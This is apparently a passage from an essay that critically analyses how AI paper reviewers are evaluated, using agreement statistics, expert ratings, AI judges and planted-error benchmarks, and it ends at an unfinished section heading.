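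An AI trained on human reviews is especially likely to break the second assumption, because its training rewards it for copying the reviewers' mistakes as well as their good judgments. Some evidence suggests that AI models share at least one human prejudice, a bias towards prestigious universities. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a fairly old model, ten papers published in a leading journal and varied only the authors' names and universities. In every field, the model gave the same papers lower quality scores when the authors supposedly worked at a less prestigious university. Howell and colleagues also cite a randomised trial that found a similar pattern in human reviewing at an economics journal, where hiding authors' identities reduced acceptance rates for authors from top institutions.

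Hiding authors' names may not stop an AI from identifying them. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers until Howell and colleagues reworded the titles and abstracts.

A shared prejudice doesn't always make the certificate's main conclusion false. Suppose that prejudice makes reviewers' shared opinion wrong on 20% of papers, and that each committee follows this opinion 86.7% of the time and departs from it at random otherwise. An AI that always follows the shared opinion is right on 80% of papers, so it is better than the committees, which are right on only 72%. But the method would put this AI's accuracy at 95% or more. It would rate a perfect AI far lower, because a perfect AI matches the majority on only about 77% of papers.

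### A certificate for rejecting everything

A program that rejects every paper does as well on accuracy as it does on raw agreement. If errors are independent and equally likely, as in the three-committee calculation, only about 13% of the NeurIPS papers would deserve acceptance. The program would therefore be right on 87.1% of papers, slightly more than the 86.7% for a real committee.

The method wouldn't certify that program on ordinary acceptances, but it might on the more selective choice of orals and spotlights. One NeurIPS committee chose 29 of the 882 papers for these, the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on 94.6% of papers, almost always because neither chose the paper. With three such committees, the guaranteed bound would be 98.2%. A majority would choose at most about 1% of papers, so a program that chose nothing would match it on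 about 99% and could be certified. The certificate might even be true, since the program would never choose a bad paper, but the program would be useless for finding the best ones.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask a more modest question, which is whether a researcher who needs labels can justify using an AI instead of hiring another person. Their test, the alt-test for short, needs at least three people to label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are often enough. It works as follows:

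1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how well that person's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and do the same for the AI.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the AI matches the others at least as well as the left-out person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the AI does. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
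4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the AI's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share. If so, the AI beats that annotator.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

An AI that passes represents the group about as well as one more member would, after an allowance for cost. It may still be worse than the people it replaces. With an allowance of 0.2 and enough items, an AI could pass even if it matched the other experts less well than the left-out expert did on 30% of items and better on only 15%.

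The test doesn't reward an AI for being right when the group is wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible AI, by their measure, always gives the majority's label, or the average when the labels are numbers. An AI reviewer that found a flaw every human had missed would score lower on that paper than the human it was compared with. To show that an AI outperforms people, Calderon and colleagues recommend a version of the test that compares both with known correct answers and sets ε to zero.

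The alt-test can also be too easy when one label is much more common than the others. If three NeurIPS committees were the annotators, and each pair again agreed as often as the real two did, a program that rejects every paper would almost certainly pass with 100 papers and the allowance for experts. The program would differ from the left-out committee only on the 22.7% of papers that committee accepts. Another committee would reject 50.6% of those papers and accept 49.4%, so the program would match the other committees very slightly better than the left-out committee does. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

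Low agreement among the humans can distort the result in either direction. If the remaining annotators contradict each other, whether the AI or the left-out person matches them better is partly luck, so a good AI may fail. But inconsistent annotators are also easy to beat, so a mediocre AI may pass, and a researcher could choose weak annotators to make this happen. Calderon and colleagues found both effects in simulations. They advise researchers to report how much the annotators agreed and, if agreement is low, to use a smaller allowance and more items. A pass or a fail on paper reviews therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how much the reviewers agreed.

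Most conferences couldn't run the original test because different people review each paper. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to this situation. The adapted test draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's, and compares agreement within the mixed groups with agreement within the all-human ones. It repeats this many times with resampled items and labels. By default, the AI passes if the test can rule out that it increases disagreement by more than 10%. Across 20 datasets, which may not resemble paper reviewing, AI models passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each.

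Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. First-round scores at ICLR are close to that minimum, with a correlation of roughly 0.2 between two reviewers. Passing would again mean only that the AI preserves what the reviewers have in common, including any shared bias.

### Experts and guessers can get similar scores

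When other experts are split, an expert barely outscores random guessing, even with an unbiased reference. Elangovan and colleagues explain this by treating the expert as a biased coin that matches the majority label with probability p, where p is the share of experts who favour that label.

An expert has about a 99% chance of scoring at least 80 out of 100 when p is 0.9, and about a one in 60,000 chance when p is 0.6.

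With two possible labels and p above 0.5, a large enough test can still separate experts from guessers, at least when chance is the only problem. Less certain labels require a larger test. An evaluator needs about 390 items for each reviewer to distinguish a 60% score from a 50% score with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 20 to distinguish 90% from 50%.

But a larger sample doesn't help if the AI does badly mainly on the clear items, as it did with medical devices in the chest X-ray study. This may not show up in the overall scores. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 had an F1 score of 0.66 across all 500 X-rays, compared with an average of 0.68 for the radiologists. On the images where the answer key was unanimous, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70, but only about six of those images showed an enlarged heart, so the size of this gap is very uncertain.

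Uncertain labels can also put AI models in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on the images where the five radiologists split three to two, but Gemini 3 was better where they were unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that when there are two possible labels, overall scores below 80% are not a reliable basis for judging a model's quality. One NeurIPS committee matches another on 77% of papers, so even a reviewer as good as a whole committee would score below 80% overall against a committee's decisions.

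Testing only on papers where the committees agree would make the labels more certain and help catch an AI reviewer that makes obvious mistakes. But it would be a poor way to find one that is better than humans, because the AI could at best match the committees on those papers, and it would be marked wrong if it correctly disagreed with them.

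## Can experts tell which review is better?

Another way to test an AI reviewer is to ignore its verdict and have someone judge the review itself. The judge can assess whether each criticism is true and worth making without knowing whether the paper deserved acceptance. The judge can also give the AI credit for noticing something every human reviewer missed. But judges can also disagree with each other about how good a review is.

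### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 criticisms

The most careful study of this kind is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, cited earlier for its comparison of overlapping criticisms. Its raters were 45 scientists, about half of them faculty members, who spent 469 hours on 82 papers in their own subfields, mostly from *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the human reviews, and the authors had posted their manuscripts online before review, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the human reviewers.

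GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the papers. They could open the supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publisher's own sites. Each could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to support them with quotations.

The scientists judged each criticism in up to three steps. They first decided whether it was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. If so, they rated it as significant (fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper), marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The researchers call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, well supported and has the highest significance rating. Each scientist also picked the best and the worst of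 the paper's human reviews.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers made incorrect criticisms more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.009), but the other two models' leads could easily be.

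These are percentages, though, and the human reviewers wrote much more. Across the 109 sets of ratings (two scientists rated some of the papers), the top-rated human made about 5.0 fully positive criticisms per paper. GPT-5.2 made about 2.4, close to the lowest-rated human's 2.2. The researchers describe the limit of five criticisms as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but it seems more likely to have helped them, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms will leave out minor ones that would have lowered its percentage.

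The scientists' opinions of whole reviews fit the counts better than the percentages. They thought GPT-5.2's review was at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, Claude's in 32.1%, and Gemini's in 30.3%.

This is still a good result for the AI reviewers, because the best of three humans is hard to beat. A fourth human who was equally good on average would write the best review about 25% of the time, or a little more if ties count, as they did here. The same human would beat the worst of the three about 75% of the time, and the AI reviewers matched or beat the lowest-rated human in 60% to 73% of cases. By this comparison, Claude and Gemini were roughly as good as one more human reviewer, perhaps slightly worse, and GPT-5.2 was somewhat better.

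The study's design limits these results in two ways. The scientists could tell which reviews came from an AI, since the final survey asked about the AI reviewers separately and the AI criticisms, with their many quotations, looked nothing like the human ones. Every paper in the sample was also eventually published, so the study can't show whether an AI reviewer would catch a flaw serious enough to justify rejecting a paper.

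### What the AI reviewers got wrong

The scientists also left 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviews, which the researchers sorted into 16 types. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail about its simulations and fits for others to reproduce the result. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing but called it irrelevant, because physicists at CERN keep such material internal.

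The next most common complaints were about demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope (46 comments) and claims that something was missing when it was in the paper (37). For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality paper had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The paper included an equation for that correction, and the scientist cited the line numbers.

We can be much surer about the second mistake than about the first, because anyone can open the air-quality paper and find the equation. In the physics example, GPT-5.2 and the scientist agreed about the facts and differed only on whether the omission was acceptable because it is customary in the field. Physicists who follow that custom know it best, but they aren't necessarily the best judges of whether it's a good one. If an AI reviewer correctly identified a weakness in a field's normal practice, experts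 from that field might well rate the criticism poorly.

Another 132 comments praised the AI reviewers, most often for statistical and methodological rigour (45) and for inspecting the code (28). One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared the equations in a physics paper with the paper's code, which the scientist rarely does because it takes so long.

### How far did the scientists agree?

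For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated all the criticisms independently, which gave 908 criticisms with two ratings:

| Judgment | Criticisms compared | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Evidence | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The same ratings of correctness have a kappa of 0.28, which is "fair" by the usual rules of thumb, and an AC1 of 0.82, which is "almost perfect". The researchers rely mainly on AC1, which Baethge and colleagues preferred when most verdicts are the same.

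The numbers in the table are enough to reconstruct what happened. The scientists compared significance only for criticisms that both considered correct, so there were 743 of those. With 85.8% agreement, both must have called another 36 incorrect and split on the remaining 129. Overall, 88.9% of the ratings were "correct". Kappa's estimate of chance agreement, C, and AC1's estimate, E, are then

C = 0.889² + 0.111² ≈ 0.803

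E = 2 × 0.889 × 0.111 ≈ 0.197

which give

κ = (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) ≈ 0.28

AC1 = (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) ≈ 0.82

So the two statistics differ only because kappa assumes that luck alone would produce agreement on 80% of the criticisms and AC1 assumes 20%.

A test of reviewers depends on whether experts can identify the incorrect criticisms. When one scientist marked a criticism as incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time (72 of 201 ratings). This is well above the 11% expected by chance, but it means that a second scientist would disagree with most "incorrect" ratings. A rater who marked every criticism as correct without reading any of them would agree with a real scientist 88.9% of the time. The AC1 would be about 0.88, higher than the 0.82 between two real scientists, while kappa would be 0. The scientists' AC1 therefore offers little reassurance about the difference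 between GPT-5.2's 86.2% and the top-rated human's 92.3%.

Scientists agreed poorly about significance. They agreed on 59.9% of the criticisms, but would have agreed on about 42% by choosing among the three categories at random in the same proportions. GPT-5.2's lead on the combined measure depends mostly on significance, since it was behind on correctness and only slightly ahead on evidence.

Random disagreement can't explain that lead, though. Suppose that a scientist gives the fully positive rating to a share s of the criticisms that deserve it and a share f of those that don't. If a fraction p of a reviewer's criticisms deserve it, then

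observed rate = f + (s − f) × p

and the observed difference between two reviewers is (s − f) times the real one. Because s − f is less than 1, random errors make a lead look smaller than it is. If scientists give the rating about as often as criticisms deserve it, and make their errors independently, kappa is equal to (s − f)². With a kappa of 0.3, close to the values for correctness and significance, s − f would be about 0.55. A lead of nearly 12 points would then correspond to a real lead of more than 20.

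All this assumes that the scientists made the same kinds of error about humans and AIs, which they may not have. If the AI reviewers' neat formatting and long quotations made their criticisms seem more significant than they were, s and f would be higher for the AI reviewers, and GPT-5.2 could be ahead without having better judgment. Recruiting more scientists would not fix this if they all reacted to the formatting the same way.

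### King and Worthington's test

King and Worthington wanted to compare an AI with human reviewers working under the best possible conditions. Their manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts to read an anonymous draft and write at least a page and a half of constructive comments before the authors submit it to a journal. King and Worthington used all 124 eligible manuscripts submitted from 2019 to 2026, which had 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their human review as high or very high.

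Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it had the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a custom prompt and web search, which it used about 12 times per review.

King and Worthington used GPT-5.5 as the AI judge because it comes from a different company than Claude, which would otherwise have been judging its own work. GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the tuned AI reviews won 132 comparisons and the human reviews won none. In the other two pairs, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order changed.

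GPT-5.5 read the reviews but not the manuscripts for this overall ranking. In a later check it had the manuscripts too, and the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 comparisons (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing which review was the AI's and without reading the manuscripts. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. According to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the editors agreed with each other 80% of the time and with GPT-5.5, the AI judge, 87% of the time. 新智元 takes this as a sign that editors' judgments are closer to the AI judge's than to their colleagues'.

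That is a misreading, because if GPT-5.5 chose the AI review every time, its agreement with the editors only reflects that they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 pairs. A program that always picked the AI review would have done equally well. The editors' agreement with each other is also close to chance. If each editor picked the AI review at random 87% of the time, they would agree on about 77% of pairs (0.867² + 0.133²), so 80% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.13.

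The editors must have judged some of the same pairs, or they could not have an agreement rate. If all three judged the same ten pairs, only one pattern fits both the 80% agreement rate and the four votes for human reviews. The AI review won seven pairs unanimously and two by two votes to one, and it lost one by two votes to one. Nine wins out of ten is decent evidence that editors prefer these AI reviews, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Counting the 30 judgments separately would overstate the evidence, because three editors judged each pair.

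### Do the robustness checks rule out a biased judge?

新智元 describes in detail the many checks that King and Worthington ran on the AI judge's results. They first checked whether length explained the AI reviews' advantage. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns raised by humans than individual human reviewers did, but that this advantage largely disappeared after controlling for length. In King and Worthington's data, however, the AI review won all 44 pairs in which the two reviews were about equally long.

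The second was style. Claude rewrote all 134 human reviews to sound like an AI while keeping their arguments. The rewritten reviews still won no comparisons, and their average rating fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10.

King and Worthington also checked whether Claude might have seen the published versions of older manuscripts in its training data. Without web access, its reviews scored 8.2 on manuscripts from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 on those from 2025 and 2026, so memory probably didn't affect the scores much. When Claude and GPT took turns as reviewer and judge, AI reviews won more than 90% of 416 comparisons.

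These checks make it unlikely that a preference for AI-sounding prose explains the result, but they don't rule out a preference for the kinds of points that AI models make. The largest gaps were in the ratings for sources (9.55 for the tuned AI and 4.73 for the humans) and for figures and tables (7.57 and 2.95), and many human reviews had not discussed the figures at all. The AI's lead on sources depended heavily on web search; without it, the AI won only 62% of those comparisons. GPT-5.5 evidently gives higher ratings to reviews with complete coverage, whereas an author might prefer a review that makes one deep objection to the method and doesn't mention the figures.

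A separate check of the reviews' accuracy is more informative, because their claims can be compared with the manuscript. An AI model split each human review and each matched AI review into individual claims about the manuscript, then looked for evidence against them. For example, a reviewer might complain that a paper had no robustness checks when Section 5 reported some. The model found errors in 15.9% of the human claims it assessed (152 of 956) and 5.5% of the AI claims (57 of 1,039). When people rechecked 90 of its decisions, they disagreed with three, all of which had wrongly faulted Claude. The model also caught all 258 false statements that the researchers had inserted into the reviews.

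The 45 scientists, by contrast, found the AI reviewers less accurate than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The lowest-rated humans were correct less often than any of the AIs, so the choice of comparison explains part of the difference between the two studies' results. King and Worthington also used a newer Claude model, and the studies measured different things. The scientists judged whether an alleged problem was really a problem, while the accuracy check tested only whether the manuscript contradicted the reviewer. GPT-5.2's complaint about the CERN paper would pass the accuracy check because the details were missing from the manuscript.

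*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects other objections to the study. Critics pointed out that the sample contained little qualitative work, that an AI model had generated the areas in which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts in the manuscripts' subjects. The objection about the areas doesn't affect the overall ranking, which didn't use them. The objection about the editors is more serious because they also hadn't read the manuscripts.

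King and Worthington did not measure whether revisions improved the papers or evaluate any publication decisions, and they want more evidence before applying the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the study supports using AI to help authors but does not address how editors decide what to publish. This seems right, since rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal.

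### Authors and editors elsewhere

The survey of authors and committee members at AAAI-26 was also favourable to AI. They rated the AI reviews above the human ones at identifying technical errors, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a paper on finance and accounting research. Li notes that authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but that the top three weaknesses they reported in the AI reviews were poor big-picture judgment, nitpicking and verbosity.

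The comparison wasn't quite fair to the human reviewers. Everyone knew which review was the AI's, and the AI review had no score and required no reply. Authors were therefore comparing people who could get their paper rejected with a system that could not. An author who has just received a low score may be less willing to credit the reviewer's technical insight.

King and Worthington cite two studies at journals with conflicting results. In a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* by Rajakumar and colleagues (2026), the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) had two editors of a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews an AI had written. The editors rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

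These two results could both be correct, even for the same reviews. A set of human reviews can contain more varied points, as expected from people who rarely make the same criticism, while each AI review is clearer and better organised.

Lemberger and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to compare AI reviews with human ones. According to Li, authors rated the human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Respondents overwhelmingly preferred using AI to check their own manuscripts before submission over using it to replace human reviewers. But people can want a human to judge their work even if they think an AI would give better comments, so this preference is weak evidence of which reviews are better.

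### Are Li's objections fair?

Li objects that AI judges are unreliable because AI models think alike, and that editors who have not read a paper closely can't assess a review's scientific depth. Both objections apply to King and Worthington's overall rankings. Their style check answers only part of the objection to AI judges. The objection to editors seems correct, because somebody who hasn't read the paper would struggle to tell a confident criticism that is wrong from one that is right.

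The 45 scientists were experts in the subject and spent about four hours on each set of ratings, so neither objection applies to them. They still considered GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one about half the time.

Li concludes that AI review is generally not better "when you ask the authors or the reviewers", but his examples don't show this very clearly. In Lemberger and colleagues' study, authors favoured the human reviews, while authors at AAAI-26 favoured the AI ones in more categories. Li acknowledges that authors may prefer whichever review means less work for them.

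His complaint about AI reviews with more than 30 bullet points is harder to test against these studies because none of them evaluated such reviews. The 45 scientists saw at most five criticisms from each AI, and King and Worthington's tuned prompt told Claude to start with the two or three most important problems and not to pad the review. A busy reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may not give it such instructions. Li was probably looking at very different AI reviews from the ones King and Worthington saw, which could explain much of their disagreement.

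Some public tools produce long lists of criticisms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* includes a benchmark in which an AI judge applies the scientists' criteria to new reviews. One tool, OpenAIReview, made an average of 18.6 criticisms per paper, and the AI judge rated only 57.6% of them correct, important and well supported. An author who had to answer every point would spend time on about eight criticisms per paper that the judge rated wrong, minor or poorly supported.

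### What can each kind of judge see?

The studies used four kinds of judge, and each has its own blind spots:

| Judge | Knowledge of the paper | Likely biases |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Know it best | Favour praise and requests for little work, and may resent a reviewer who gave a low score |
| Editors | Know what reviews usually look like, but may not have read the paper | Favour reviews that look thorough |
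| Experts in the field | Know the field, and can read the paper if given several hours | Share the field's customs and prejudices |
| AI judges | Can check every line if they have the manuscript | Favour text by AI models, and may favour long answers or whichever comes first |

AI judges are the most tempting choice because they are much cheaper than experts. The 45-scientist study took 469 hours of expert time, and nobody will repeat that for every new model. Some of the biases are also easy to control. King and Worthington controlled for order by showing GPT-5.5 every pair in both orders, and for length by comparing reviews of similar length.

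AI judges' preference for their own work is harder to deal with. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* cites several studies in which AI judges showed this bias. King and Worthington tried to avoid it by using a judge from a different company than the reviewer. However, they cite Laurito and colleagues (2025), who showed that AI models can prefer text written by other AI models, so using a different company's judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

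The benchmark shows how an AI judge can match experts on individual criticisms but give quite different results overall. On the 908 criticisms with two human ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists 87.9% of the time on correctness, 56.7% on significance and 85.6% on evidence. The scientists agreed with each other at similar rates, and the researchers treat this as validation. But a judge that marked every criticism as correct would have agreed with the scientists on correctness about 89% of the time.

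The average ratings were much further apart:

| AI reviewer | Fully positive, according to scientists | Fully positive, according to the benchmark's AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The AI judge ranked the three models in the same order as the scientists did, but rated GPT-5.2 and Claude much higher. Some of the difference may come from the benchmark's slightly smaller set of papers, but the 29-point difference for GPT-5.2 is large. The researchers list being too lenient about technically detailed criticisms among the AI judge's failures. If an evaluator used scientists' ratings for the top-rated human and this judge's ratings for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 would appear to win by about 41 points instead of 12.

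Using experts instead of an AI judge avoids this error, but the experts seem to disagree about which criticisms matter roughly as much as reviewers disagree about which papers to accept. The experts' kappa for significance was 0.31, compared with 0.345 for the two NeurIPS committees' decisions in 2021, though kappas from such different settings are only loosely comparable.

So judging reviews avoids only part of the disagreement problem. Evaluators can settle factual claims about what a paper contains by checking the paper. But the only available standard for a criticism's significance is still the opinion of experts, who often disagree. With enough papers, expert ratings can show that scientists find GPT-5.2's criticisms more significant than those of the best human reviewer, but not whether the scientists are right.

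## Can planted errors serve as the answer key?

An evaluator can also create an answer key by deliberately putting a mistake into a paper. The evaluator usually takes a real paper, introduces a definite error (for example, by flipping a sign in an equation), asks for a review, and checks whether the reviewer names the error. The evaluator also gets a review of the unaltered paper, or clean copy, and counts the false alarms.

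This works even if experts disagree about the paper. The flipped sign would still be a mistake if they split evenly on whether to accept the paper, or if every human reviewer missed the error.

In an early test of this kind, Liu and Shah (*ReviewerGPT?*, 2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers with one error each and asked GPT-4 whether any of the claims were false. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) reports that GPT-4 found seven of the errors, and cites this as a sign that AI models can match human experts. But the result can't show that unless experts also look for the same 13 errors.

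### 357 errors in 30 papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a much larger test on 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine-learning ones, all posted after the models' training data ended. They used four types of error at three levels of severity: subtle, clear and blatant. These are some of the subtle and blatant ones:

| Type | Subtle | Blatant |
|---|---|---|
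| Citations | A figure quoted from an earlier paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | An upper limit from an earlier paper becomes a lower limit |
| Numerics | The abstract gives 0.35 and the body 0.34 | The abstract mentions 140 galaxies and the body analyses 14 |
| Mathematics | A plus becomes a minus in a minor term | An equation gains a term with the wrong units |
| General issues | "Affect" replaces "effect" | The abstract and the body contradict each other about computing costs |

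An AI model proposed each edit, and a program checked that it changed exactly one passage. Every paper had a clean copy and three altered copies, each with one error of each type. This produced 177 errors in the astrophysics papers (one paper had too few equations) and 180 in the machine learning papers.

Twelve systems reviewed all this, with one exception noted below. Three were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence request for a referee report, and three were the same models with almost 6,000 words of instructions on what to check. Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs, also had a short-prompt and a long-prompt version. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, combines models from three companies, checks calculations with code and downloads the cited papers. The other three were existing AI reviewers. Each cell gives the percentage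 of errors found in astrophysics, then in machine learning:

| System | Citations | Numerics | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 70.6 / 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61.0 / 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
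| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37.3 / 51.1 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 36.7 / 43.9 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 28.8 / 34.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 11.9 / 11.1 |
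| Stanford Agentic Reviewer (astrophysics only) | 9 | 53 | 50 | 51 | 40.7 |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 0 / 0 | 7 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 2.3 / 2.8 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 1.1 / 1.7 |

The choice of model mattered most. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini. The long prompt also had a large effect, raising Gemini's detection rate in machine learning from 11% to 51%.

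Skepthical clearly led on citations in astrophysics, where it was the only system required to read the cited papers. That lead disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models' training had covered that literature better. Skepthical's overall lead in astrophysics also depends on the prompt. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a 471-word version of the instructions, it found 68.9% of the errors, statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's 70.6%.

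The totals count typos the same as any other error, so a review that ignored them to concentrate on the science would lose marks. The "subtle" general issues were mostly cosmetic, and in machine learning the systems found 71% of them, compared with 45% of the "clear" ones, such as a method that contradicts the results.

### Agreement with a key and without one

Three AI judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compared every review with the list of planted errors. All three agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, and the correlation between any two judges ranged from 0.90 to 0.93.

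The judges agreed much less about the clean copies, for which they had no answer key. They had to decide for themselves whether a review's general complaints about a clean copy were justified, and their correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. Cohen's kappa was nearly the same. The lower end of this range is close to the kappa of 0.345 for the two NeurIPS committees. The answer key therefore seems to account for most of the agreement.

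A person also checked the AI judges' work on one paper, without seeing their decisions, and agreed with 127 of 132. In the other five, the judges had credited a review with finding an error and the person had not, so the detection rates may be slightly too high. The judges did not favour reviews by their own company's models, although that doesn't rule out a preference that all three share.

### How many of the flags are real?

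A reviewer could find every planted error by complaining about every sentence, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. When real errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most of a reviewer's complaints are wrong.

Suppose that a conference uses an AI reviewer to flag papers whose main result is wrong. Let p be the share of papers that are wrong, d the share of wrong papers that the AI flags, and f the share of sound papers that it flags. Then

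share of flags that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Take an AI that flags 80% of the wrong papers and 10% of the sound ones. If 50 out of 1,000 papers are wrong, it flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 sound papers. Only 30% of its flags are real. A more cautious AI that flags 60% of the wrong papers and 2% of the sound ones would do much better by this measure (the numbers are invented):

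| Share of papers that are wrong | Real flags, AI with d = 80% and f = 10% | Real flags, AI with d = 60% and f = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 97% |
| 20% | 67% | 88% |
| 5% | 30% | 61% |
| 1% | 7% | 23% |

The top row represents a test in which half the papers contain a planted error, but a conference may be closer to the bottom rows. Which AI is better depends on how bad it is to miss an error compared with making an area chair check a sound paper.

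Zubeldia and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10% for most systems. These rates are the share of a system's flags on clean copies that were clearly false, leaving out ambiguous cases, so they are not f. Skepthical's rate in astrophysics was 2.8%, or three false flags out of 106. But there were only 15 papers, so as many as a fifth of them may have received a false flag.

The detection rate and the share of false flags should be read together, because changing the prompt can raise both. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5's detection rate was 61.3% with the long prompt and 68.9% with the 471-word prompt, but the share of false flags rose from 3.4% to 17.1%.

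Mathematics is a more extreme case. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 91% of the mathematical errors planted in machine learning papers, yet 67% of the leading systems' mathematics flags on the clean copies of those papers were false. The formula predicts this if few of the clean copies contained real mathematical errors. The 67% is uncertain, though, because Skepthical's own mathematics module classified the flags as true or false. This may also have biased the results in Skepthical's favor, since the same module was also used in writing its reviews.

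Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them but made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Most of those comments must have been about something other than the planted errors, and nobody checked whether they were right, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Systems that found more errors generally also made more comments.

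Combining different AI reviewers finds more errors. Together, Litvak's systems found 93 of the 100, but the 11 systems in his main comparison made 3,641 comments in total. Although many were surely duplicates, someone would still have to sort the rest.

### Have people looked for the same errors?

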